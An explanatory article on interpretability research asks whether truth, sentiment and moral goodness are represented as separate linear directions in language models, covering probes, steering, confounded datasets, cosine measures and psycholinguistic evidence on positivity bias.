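# Are truth, sentiment and morality separate directions inside language models?

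## What does it mean for a model to have a truth, sentiment or moral direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, using long lists of numbers to represent the text. Some properties of the text appear to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, so that the further a list lies along a direction, the more of that property the text has. Researchers have reported such directions for the truth of a statement, the pleasantness of a passage and the moral goodness of an act. People can usually keep these properties apart, recognizing for example that bad news can be true, but it is less clear that language models do. A model learns all three from the same human text, and a researcher looking for one of them can easily find a direction that mixes it with another.

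### From text to directions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). An activation is the list of numbers for a token at a given layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how activations build up in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model studied in *The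 Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) has 8,192.

Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from one token's stream to another's, so a single token can carry a fact about a whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found what appears to be the truth of a statement represented at its last word and closing full stop. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) similarly found sentiment represented at commas and full stops.

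Researchers look for truth as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of all the entries in the list, rather than as a single entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the layers' weights to match, and get exactly the same output, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with a single entry.

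The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. An early hint came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The hypothesis does not hold in general, because some models represent the days of the week in a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a direction is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a great deal, as the survey shows with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers used linear methods to read off which squares held black stones and which held white, accuracy was 62 to 75 per cent. When they looked for "my" stones and "your" stones instead, it rose to 99 per cent. "The truth direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction that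 separates certain true statements from certain false ones at one layer of one model.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on true statements and on false ones, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average for the true statements and μ⁻ the average for the false. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight vector w, adjusting it until

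p(x) = σ(w · x)

comes out near 1 for activations x of true statements and near 0 for false ones; σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w then serves as the direction.

Neither method needs much data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares them using 50 positive and 50 negative samples per concept. An early method called activation addition used a single pair, "Love" minus "Hate", according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a larger version of the recipe. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all of them. Because the resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated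 to emotion, the team removed from them the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

Researchers use a direction in three main ways. Projection reads it, by giving the position of an activation along the direction as a single number:

s = r · x, where r is θ scaled to length 1

Steering adds the direction to the activation while the model runs, in order to change the output. In the notation of *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), with θ for the direction, this is

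x′ = x + αθ

where α sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, for which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the formula

x′ = x − r(r · x)

Some experiments subtract twice that amount, which flips the component to the opposite sign instead of deleting it.

### Truth, valence and moral goodness

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" only for whether a declarative statement fits the facts, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false. They leave out answers to questions, insincere opinions, and compliance with an instruction to answer wrongly. They also acknowledge that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate "true" from "widely believed", so a direction found with them might track either. Ying and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their five types of truth include ethical statements, such as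 "I told the jury the correct information", which fall outside factual truth.

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces the idea to work by Osgood and colleagues in 1957, who had people rate words on scales between opposites and found that a few dimensions, including evaluation, captured much of the variation. Psychologists now commonly pair valence with arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant). Large dictionaries of these ratings exist, including one listed in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) that covers about 20,000 English terms. Sentiment is the valence that a text expresses, such as the unpleasantness of a toothache in a complaint about one.

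Moral goodness is how right or wrong people judge an act to be. For *Value Entanglement* (2026), Cho, Li and Leshinskaya asked people to rate acts from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). Donating a kidney to save a stranger averaged about 9, and selling counterfeit cancer medicine to desperate patients averaged about −8. The paper starts from the premise that people know deeds, meals and sentences are good in different ways, even though English uses the same word for all three.

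None of these properties entails another. Truth and valence, for instance, can occur in any combination:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Penicillin cures many infections. | Smallpox killed millions. |
| **False** | Every cancer has been cured. | Penicillin killed half of Europe. |

The pleasantness of a sentence can also differ from the morality of what it describes. "The swindlers toasted their stolen fortune with champagne and danced until dawn" is cheerful but describes a wrong, while "The nurse held the dying boy's hand until morning" is sad but describes a kindness. Either sentence could be true or false.

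Properties that are logically independent can still be correlated in the text a model learns from. Cho and colleagues note that moral wrongs are also negatively valenced, and one would expect many more grim accounts of crimes than cheerful ones.

### Three senses of entanglement

Researchers use "entanglement" to mean an overlap between two directions, a probe that has learned the wrong property, or the side effects of an intervention. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

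Overlapping geometry means that two directions are not at right angles. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Some overlap may be unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one changes at least one other. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but demand for them is high. According to Elhage and colleagues, one component of a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

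A confounded probe is one that has learned a second property because that property varied together with the intended one in the training examples. This can happen even when the geometry is perfectly clean. Suppose a model stores truth along one axis and pleasantness along another at right angles to it, and that pleasantness varies three times as much. The four sentences might then sit at these points:

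- Penicillin cures many infections: (1, 3)
- Smallpox killed millions: (1, −3)
- Every cancer has been cured: (−1, 3)
- Penicillin killed half of Europe: (−1, −3)

A researcher who uses only the two penicillin sentences gets a difference of means of (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), which is mostly pleasantness. A probe that uses this direction classifies both of its training sentences correctly. But it gives "Smallpox killed millions" a score of 2 − 18 = −16 and "Every cancer has been cured" a score of −2 + 18 = 16, so it labels the true sentence false and the false one true. With all four sentences, the pleasantness cancels and the difference of means is (2, 0), which is truth alone. A set of examples that includes every combination of truth and pleasantness is called a crossed design.

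Conversely, a probe can respond to only one of two overlapping directions. Let truth lie along (1, 0) and pleasantness along (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.6. A probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) responds to truth but not to pleasantness, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Marks and Tegmark describe logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, as tilting away from an interfering feature in this way. They count it as a weakness, since the tilted probe no longer points along the truth direction. The overlap still affects interventions, because ablating (1, 0) removes truth but also changes the pleasantness direction to (0, 0.8), which weakens pleasantness by a fifth.

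Crosstalk is a change in one concept or behaviour that results from steering or ablating another. It can appear even where the other kinds of evidence suggest separation, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrate most clearly in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known labels for sentiment, tense, grammatical voice and subject area. They ran these through two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a few active features out of a large set. The features looked well separated when measured by correlation, and most tracked only one concept.

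The team then steered the best feature for each concept and compared its effect on that concept with its summed effects on all the others. The average ratio was below 1 in every configuration they report, ranging from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the effect of adding their separate results, so each feature was shifting several concepts by itself, and interference between features did not explain the side effects.

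The problem is probably smaller with gentler interventions, because the team set each feature to five times its highest normal value. The four concepts also did not include truth or morality. Still, the result shows that features can look separate even when changing one affects another.

Part of the explanation may be that a direction useful for detecting a concept need not be the one that controls it. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes discriminative directions, along which a model's inputs differ, from steering directions, which change its outputs. For example, steering along a direction can change whether the next verb is singular or plural even if singular and plural inputs do not differ along it. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Ying and colleagues found that steering with directions that detect truth across many kinds of statement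 slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering with directions specific to one kind of statement improved them. *Parasite Features* also allows that two directions can influence each other while later computation offsets the effect in normal operation, so a clear geometric overlap might never show in the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Why the distinction matters

Ying and colleagues want probes for truth because people cannot always check what a model writes, but may be able to detect when the model represents its own output as false. A probe that detected pleasantness instead of truth would pass comforting falsehoods and flag unwelcome facts. Developers who steer a model towards honesty also need to know whether they are making its output gloomier or its moral judgements harsher.

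The same concern applies to belief edits, which are deliberate changes to what a model treats as true. Some edits should change moral judgements, since a model that comes to treat a medicine as counterfeit should rate selling it as worse. The concern is that an edit could also change unrelated moral judgements, for example if teaching a model that penicillin killed half of Europe altered how it judges theft.

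## How can one tell whether two directions are separate?

The angle between a truth direction and a sentiment direction at the same layer of a model is, on its own, a poor guide to whether they are separate. Both directions are only estimates, and the angle depends on how one measures length in activation space. Researchers can also examine a probe's output on new examples, or what changes when they steer the model.

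### Cosine similarity

For two directions a and b,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a near-zero cosine is weak evidence that they are separate. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, or 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It is also hard to say what counts as a large cosine, because activations do not spread evenly over all the dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied effectively vary along fewer than 100. A cosine of 0.1 is about nine times the chance level for 8,192 dimensions, but it is ordinary for random directions confined to 100.

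Two probes can also be closely related despite a low cosine. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on definitions ("A triangle has three sides") and another on empirical facts. The cosine between the two was near zero, yet the first probe separated true from false empirical statements almost perfectly. This can happen because most dimensions barely vary, so their weights hardly affect a probe's scores but still count fully towards the cosine. For example, if activations have three entries with variances of 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001, probes with weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have a cosine of about 0.01 but give nearly identical scores.

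A high cosine is no easier to interpret, since it may come from the examples rather than from the model.

### How a confound enters a direction

Let each statement have a truth value t, which is +1 if it is true and −1 if false, and a sentiment s, which is +1 if it is pleasant and −1 if not. Suppose the model stores the two with no overlap at all:

x = t·u + s·v + noise

where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Half the statements are true and half are pleasant, and t and s have correlation ρ. If ρ = 0.6, then 80 per cent of the true statements are pleasant and 80 per cent of the false ones are unpleasant.

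Among the true statements t is always 1 and s averages ρ, so their mean activation is u + ρv. The mean for the false statements is −u − ρv. The difference of means is

θ = 2(u + ρv)

which tilts towards sentiment by exactly the correlation in the examples. At ρ = 0.6 its cosine with the sentiment axis v is 0.6/√1.36, or about 0.51, although the model's own truth and sentiment axes are perpendicular. Using u + 0.6v as a probe gives these average scores:

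- True and pleasant: 1.6
- True and unpleasant: 0.4
- False and pleasant: −0.4
- False and unpleasant: −1.6

The signs are all correct, but unwelcome truths are close to the boundary. With a noise variance of 0.1 in every direction, the probe misclassifies about 14 per cent of unwelcome truths and almost no welcome ones.

A classifier can do better by taking into account how examples of the same class vary. Among the true statements alone, truth is constant while pleasantness still varies, with variance 1 − ρ². Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, divides the difference of means by this within-class variation. With noise variance σ², the weight on v relative to the weight on u becomes

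ρσ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²)

For σ² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, that is 0.06/0.74, or about 0.08. The correction weakens as the correlation grows:

| Correlation ρ | Relative weight on sentiment, difference of means | Relative weight on sentiment, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 1, every true statement in the examples is pleasant and every false one is unpleasant. No method of analysis can then tell from these examples whether a probe detects truth, pleasantness or a blend of the two. The only remedy is to add statements that break the pattern, such as true but unpleasant ones.

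The problem is worse when sentiment is the stronger signal. If pleasantness varies k times as much as truth, the difference of means is proportional to u + kρv, and a true but unpleasant statement scores 1 − k²ρ. For k = 3, as in the earlier penicillin example, any correlation above one ninth makes that score negative.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, produced this failure in real models. One of their concepts was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In the training examples, 95 per cent of the singular subjects came in simple phrases and 95 per cent of the plural ones came with a relative clause, as in "The boys that the father visits", so number and phrase structure had a correlation of 0.9. They then tested the resulting directions with the correlation intact, removed and reversed. At layer 10 of GPT-2, the difference-of-means direction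 scored 93.3, 50.0 and 6.0 per cent on the three tests. A probe that detected only the relative clause would have scored 95, 50 and 5 per cent.

Logistic regression did only slightly better, at 93.2, 56.6 and 19.2 per cent. In the toy model the gain would be larger, but that model assumes that the classifier knows the covariance exactly and that noise is low. A real probe estimates its weights from limited data. It is also trained to predict the label, and a confound that predicts the label 95 per cent of the time helps it do that. Karlekar and colleagues' own method fits one direction shared by all contexts plus a separate adjustment for each. The shared direction scored 99.4, 90.9 and 84.5 per cent. The method needs labels for the confound, so it cannot correct for a confound that nobody has identified.

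### Weighting the cosine by the data

Ying and colleagues replace the plain cosine between two probes' weights, w_A and w_B, with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each pair of entries varies together, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. The covariance of the two probes' scores is w_AᵀΣw_B, so the formula gives the ordinary correlation between the scores. In the three-entry example above, this correlation is 0.99, while the plain cosine was 0.01.

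This measure predicts how well a truth probe trained on one dataset works on another. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine. In simulations with five different data distributions, its R² stayed between 0.957 and 0.999, while the plain cosine's ranged from 0.012 to 0.553.

The near-perfect fit is not very surprising, because a probe trained on the test dataset usually separates that dataset's true and false statements almost completely. Its scores therefore nearly match the labels, and correlating another probe's scores with those scores is close to measuring the other probe's accuracy. The weighted cosine explains why transfer succeeds or fails, but it is hardly independent evidence.

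Weighting the cosine by Σ also reintroduces any confound in the data. In the toy model, u and v are perpendicular and each measures only its own concept. On statements with ρ = 0.6 and noise variance 0.1, their weighted cosine is still 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, because truth and pleasantness are correlated in those statements. To find out whether the model separates the two, a researcher has to compute Σ from examples in which they are uncorrelated.

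### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection to the plain cosine, which is that it can change while the model's predictions stay the same. At its last step, a model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation by a vector stored for that word, and only the product affects the output. Tripling the first entry of every word vector and dividing the first entry of every final activation by three would leave every prediction unchanged, so nothing in training favors the original vectors over the rescaled ones. But two differences between word vectors that started as (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

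Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that probe weights and steering vectors respond to such a change in opposite ways. Stretching an axis lengthens differences between activations along it, but a probe's weight on that axis must shrink to keep the probe's scores the same. Software stores both as lists of the same length, and researchers routinely compare them by cosine, but this assumes a particular way of measuring angles. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's angles are facts about that model, since it has one definite set of numbers, but point out that any broader conclusion requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs.

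Park and colleagues propose to choose the geometry by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, since a word cannot be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors under which separable concepts come out perpendicular. Assuming that one such concept tells you nothing about another in a word picked at random from the vocabulary, they arrive at

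⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where γ stands for the word vectors and Cov(γ)⁻¹ is the inverse of their covariance matrix. Ying and colleagues multiply by a covariance where Park and colleagues divide by one, because the former compare probe weights and the latter compare differences between vectors. Both results stay the same if someone stretches an axis.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular by this measure. The exceptions mostly made sense. For example, capitalization overlapped with language, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applied the same approach to 28 contrasts between languages in three models and found them largely separable.

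For truth and sentiment, the method has serious limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) notes that it relies on pairs of single words. Such pairs exist for pleasantness, but the truth of "Smallpox killed millions" depends on the whole sentence. Park and colleagues also do not address intermediate layers, where many truth directions come from. Nor is their inner product unique, since the condition they impose leaves as many free choices as the space has dimensions, and they take the simplest option.

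In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) criticize later work that uses the same geometry to study categories and hierarchies of concepts. They argue that its perpendicularity results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Dividing by the covariance amounts to whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. They found the same perpendicular pattern in random, untrained word vectors after whitening. If that criticism also applies here, a near-zero value under the causal inner product is weak evidence about what a model has learned, and values far from zero are more informative.

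### Transfer between datasets

A more direct test is to train a probe on one set of labels and score it on another. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. If a truth probe scores 0.9 at telling pleasant from unpleasant text, it is detecting something related to pleasantness.

A probe for truth may transfer between two datasets only because they share a confound. If pleasant statements are mostly true in both, a probe for pleasantness will pass as a probe for truth. Failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction either. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on several kinds of truth at once could work on all of them, even where probes trained on one kind failed on another.

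In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On HaluEval, another test of factual errors, the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 depending on the model, while a probe unrelated to correctness would score about 0.5. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the cosine between the old and new directions had an absolute value of only 0.08. A score of 0.18 means that the probe usually ranks wrong answers above correct ones, as happens in the toy model when a strong confound reverses between datasets. The cosine alone does not show this reversal. In another test, training on several datasets together raised Mistral-7B's average transfer score on three other question sets from 0.39 to 0.81.

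Karlekar and colleagues point out that a probe can fail to transfer either because it learned a confound or because the model represents the concept differently in different contexts. To tell which, they suggest fitting a shared direction with an adjustment for each context, then swapping the adjustments and checking whether accuracy falls. In semi-artificial data where they knew the answer, swapping made almost no difference when the shared direction carried the whole concept, but a large difference when the contexts had conflicting directions.

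### Correlation on a crossed design

A cleaner test is to project the activations from a crossed set of statements onto the truth direction and correlate the results with pleasantness. On statements where truth and pleasantness are correlated at ρ = 0.6 and the noise variance is 0.1, even a perfect truth probe has a correlation of 0.57 with pleasantness. On a crossed set, that correlation falls to zero, while the contaminated direction u + 0.6v has a correlation of 0.82 with truth and 0.49 with pleasantness. The set has to be reasonably large, since chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.05 with 400 statements.

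*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) treats the problem more generally. A word's context influences both the part of its representation that carries a concept and the rest, so the two parts are correlated even if the model could vary them separately. The paper proposes measuring on an artificial distribution that pairs the two parts independently, including pairings that have zero probability in ordinary text.

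A crossed design controls only for the factors it crosses, so true and false statements with matched sentiment may still differ in length, topic or familiarity. Cho, Wu and colleagues checked length for their correctness probes and found that it scored 0.54 on its own, close to guessing. Even with a crossed design, a probe cannot show what information the model uses.

### What steering changes

Interventions test use more directly, and simple algebra gives a first prediction. Let a and b be directions of length 1. Steering along a with strength α changes the readout along b, which is the projection b · x, to

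b · (x + αa) = b · x + α cos(a, b)

because a · b is the cosine when both lengths are 1. If the cosine is 0.3, steering along a with strength 5 moves the readout along b by 1.5. Here the plain cosine is the right quantity and the covariance of the data plays no part.

A confound in the examples therefore causes a side effect when steering. Adding the contaminated truth direction from the toy model changes the truth readout by 0.86α and the sentiment readout by 0.51α, even though the model stores the two separately. Crosstalk is easiest to judge by dividing the unintended change by the intended one, which gives about 0.6 here. A small change in the sentiment readout is reassuring only if the truth readout has changed a lot. The two changes also need to be in comparable units, which can be done, for example, by dividing each by the normal spread of its readout.

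The identity holds exactly for a readout at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers process the altered activation in nonlinear ways and may not use the readout direction at all. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours and attitudes, using a difference of means each time. The identity implies the same shift in the readout for every prompt, but the model's answers moved the opposite way on about a third of the prompts. That share ranged from 3 per cent in the most reliable dataset to 50 per cent in the least reliable.

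Vectors pointing in quite different directions could also have similar effects. Braun and colleagues derived several vectors for each behaviour by wording the training prompts differently. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the different directions, because repeated samples of the same size and wording gave cosines above 0.99. Steering worked best where the differences in activations between individual pairs of matching and non-matching answers pointed the same way, and where the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis, concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple an approximation of the behaviour.

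Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction represents only one concept. In Karlekar and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, the difference of means was useless as a probe once they removed the correlation, but intervening along it still made the wrong verb form more likely than the right one. Intervening along the logistic regression direction left the right form about 22 times as likely as the wrong one. The toy model shows how this can happen. With sentiment three times as strong as truth and ρ = 0.6, the difference of means is proportional to u + 1.8v. As a probe, it mislabels unpleasant truths because sentiment outweighs truth in the score. Steering along it moves the truth readout by 0.49α and the sentiment readout by 0.87α, so someone who measured only truth would call the intervention a success and miss the larger change in sentiment.

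Park and colleagues' steering test is a good model because it measures both the intended effect and a possible side effect. Adding their male-to-female direction raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change that of "King" relative to "king". A similar test for truth and sentiment would steer along each direction in turn and measure both outcomes each time. The algebra predicts symmetrical side effects, since cos(a, b) equals cos(b, a), but the model's behaviour need not be symmetrical.

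### Random and orthogonal controls

Any large enough push can disturb a model, so researchers compare a push along the learned direction with pushes of the same size along other directions. A random direction shows the effect of an arbitrary push. An orthogonal control is a random direction with its component along the learned direction removed. In thousands of dimensions the two controls are nearly the same, because a random direction has almost no component along the learned one.

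Cho, Wu and colleagues used both controls when they steered six models along their correctness direction. They found the direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617, varying the strength from −5 to +5, where each unit was 5 per cent of the average activation's length. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56 per cent without steering, 61 per cent at −5 and 52 per cent at +5, a total improvement of 9.1 percentage points. The random direction gave −0.8 points and the orthogonal one −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. The results for all six models, in percentage points, were:

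| Model | Learned | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The evidence is strong for Qwen2-7B but not for every model. In Gemma-2-2B, both controls changed the error rate more than the learned direction did. The paper subtracts the orthogonal direction's effect from the learned direction's and reports a specific effect of 7.3 points for Gemma, but most of that difference comes from the control making answers worse. Testing many random directions per model would show how much variation to expect by chance. The scoring was also crude, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference correct answers than with the incorrect ones.

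These controls show that the choice of direction matters, but they do not show that the learned direction affects only correctness. They may also be too weak, because a random direction lies mostly in dimensions along which activations hardly vary, and the model may well be less sensitive to those. The natural control for testing whether truth is separate from sentiment is the sentiment direction, added at the same strength. If it changes the error rate as much as the truth direction does, the effect is not specific to truth.

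## Why would human text tie truth, pleasantness and goodness together?

If truth and pleasantness are correlated in a researcher's examples, the researcher can find a direction that mixes them even when the model represents them separately. A correlation in the training text is potentially more serious, because it could lead the model itself to mix them. People write more pleasant words than unpleasant ones, and they use "right" to mean both accurate and decent. Post-training might link these qualities further by rewarding answers that are accurate, agreeable and decent. The evidence for a link between pleasantness and goodness is much better than the evidence for a link between either of them and truth.

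### Positivity bias

In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that human communication is universally biased towards the positive. Drawing on small cross-cultural studies, they argued that positive words are probably more common than negative ones, more varied in use and easier to learn. Dodds, Clark and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014). They assembled 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, news, tweets, subtitles and song lyrics, and took the 5,000 to 10,000 most frequent words from each. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (most negative) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most positive). Each word received 50 ratings, for a total of about 5 million. The median was above 5 in all 24 bodies of text, and rare words were nearly as positive as common ones.

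Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer objected that the cartoon faces on the rating scale might have pushed scores up, and that a word's positivity depends on how common it is. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) replied in *Reply to Garcia et al* that, for words also covered by another large English survey, the median scores in the two surveys differed by only 0.07 points. The two sides disagree about which word list and regression to use to measure the effect of frequency, but the effect is small either way. Even on the critics' word list, average happiness rises by only about 0.09 points for each tenfold increase in frequency.

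A bigger limitation is that people rated the words in isolation. Dodds and colleagues stress that the bias does not make every text positive. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* reports that a few very frequent "positive" words, including "lol", "love" and "good", were more common in tweets from US counties with lower well-being and lower income. When the researchers removed such words, the correlation between Dodds and colleagues' word scores and happiness in Gallup surveys rose from −0.07 to 0.16.

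Positivity bias alone also can't tie pleasantness to truth. If 60 per cent of true statements and 60 per cent of false ones are pleasant, knowing that a statement is pleasant doesn't help predict whether it is true. A link requires pleasant statements to be true more often than unpleasant ones.

The words people use to affirm and deny could link truth to pleasantness. In the ratings that Dodds and colleagues list in their reply, "truly" scores 6.86, while "not" scores 3.86, "no" 3.48 and "never" 3.34. *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* hypothesizes that the word "TRUE" itself has a positive connotation, because a confirmation suggests consensus and a refutation suggests conflict. In a dataset where the true statements are affirmative and the false ones contain "not", the true statements would therefore tend to contain more pleasant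 words. But negated sentences are often true ("Penicillin does not kill viruses"), so a researcher can break this pattern by crossing truth with negation.

### Do people find pleasant claims truer?

In several experiments, people were more likely to believe claims that were framed negatively. This counts against the idea that text might also link truth with pleasantness because people believe pleasant claims more readily and repeat them as fact. Hilbig's *Sad, thus true* (2009) reports three of these experiments. One of his statistics, as Jaffé and Greifeneder (2020) describe it in *Negative Is True Here and Now*, was either that 20 per cent of marriages end in divorce within ten years or that 80 per cent last at least that long. People were more likely to accept the divorce version, although both give the same information.

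In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) found something similar with ten facts that they worded as either hazards or benefits. On a scale from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (totally true), 202 American volunteers rated the hazards 4.74 on average and the benefits 4.34. Fessler and colleagues compare this to a smoke detector. Ignoring a true warning can be fatal, while heeding a false one usually only wastes some effort, so it makes sense to err towards belief.

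The bias may not be very robust. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes the framing effect as consistent, but Jaffé and Greifeneder's results are mixed. In their first study, people judged 56 per cent of the negatively framed statements true and 44 per cent of the positively framed ones. In a later preregistered study with 134 people and 56 new statements, chosen so that high and low percentages were equally common in both framings, the figures were 61 and 62 per cent, so the overall bias disappeared. German participants were still slightly more likely to judge claims about Germany true when they were framed negatively, but this difference was not significant. For claims about Ireland, they were significantly more likely to judge the positive version true.

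There is also some weak evidence that people rate pleasant claims as truer. In *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) invented 60 false claims and wrote a pleasant and an unpleasant version of each (for example, that all the sledge dogs on Shackleton's expedition survived, or that they all died). Average truth ratings were 54 and 53 out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. Within each person's ratings, the average correlation between pleasantness and truth was 0.06. It was about 0.16 among the pleasant versions and zero among the unpleasant ones. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, putting a positive prime before a new statement did not make people more likely to judge it true.

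All of these experiments measure belief, but a model is shaped by how truth and pleasantness go together in its training text. That relationship probably varies by genre. Fessler and colleagues also found that hazards outnumber benefits among urban legends and supernatural beliefs, so falsehoods there would tend to be unpleasant. Advertising presumably supplies many pleasant falsehoods. A broad mix of training text would contain both pleasant and unpleasant statements among the true ones and the false ones.

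### Words that describe and evaluate

Pleasantness and moral goodness are much more closely linked in language. The evidence goes back to the 1950s, when Osgood collected word ratings using a method called the semantic differential. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports that three dimensions summarize such ratings, Evaluation (good–bad), Potency (strong–weak) and Activity (active–passive), and that roughly the same three appeared in many countries. Evaluation does not distinguish between kinds of goodness. Someone can rate "nurse" as both kind and beautiful while knowing that kindness is not beauty, but the ratings will still be correlated.

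English also uses words such as "right" and "good" for different kinds of value. Ben Hoffman, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), points out that people use the same words of approval and disapproval for computer code and for conduct. He suggests that a system trained to imitate human output would use this regularity to compress the text. But context usually makes clear which sense a writer intends, so a model need not merge the senses just because they share words.

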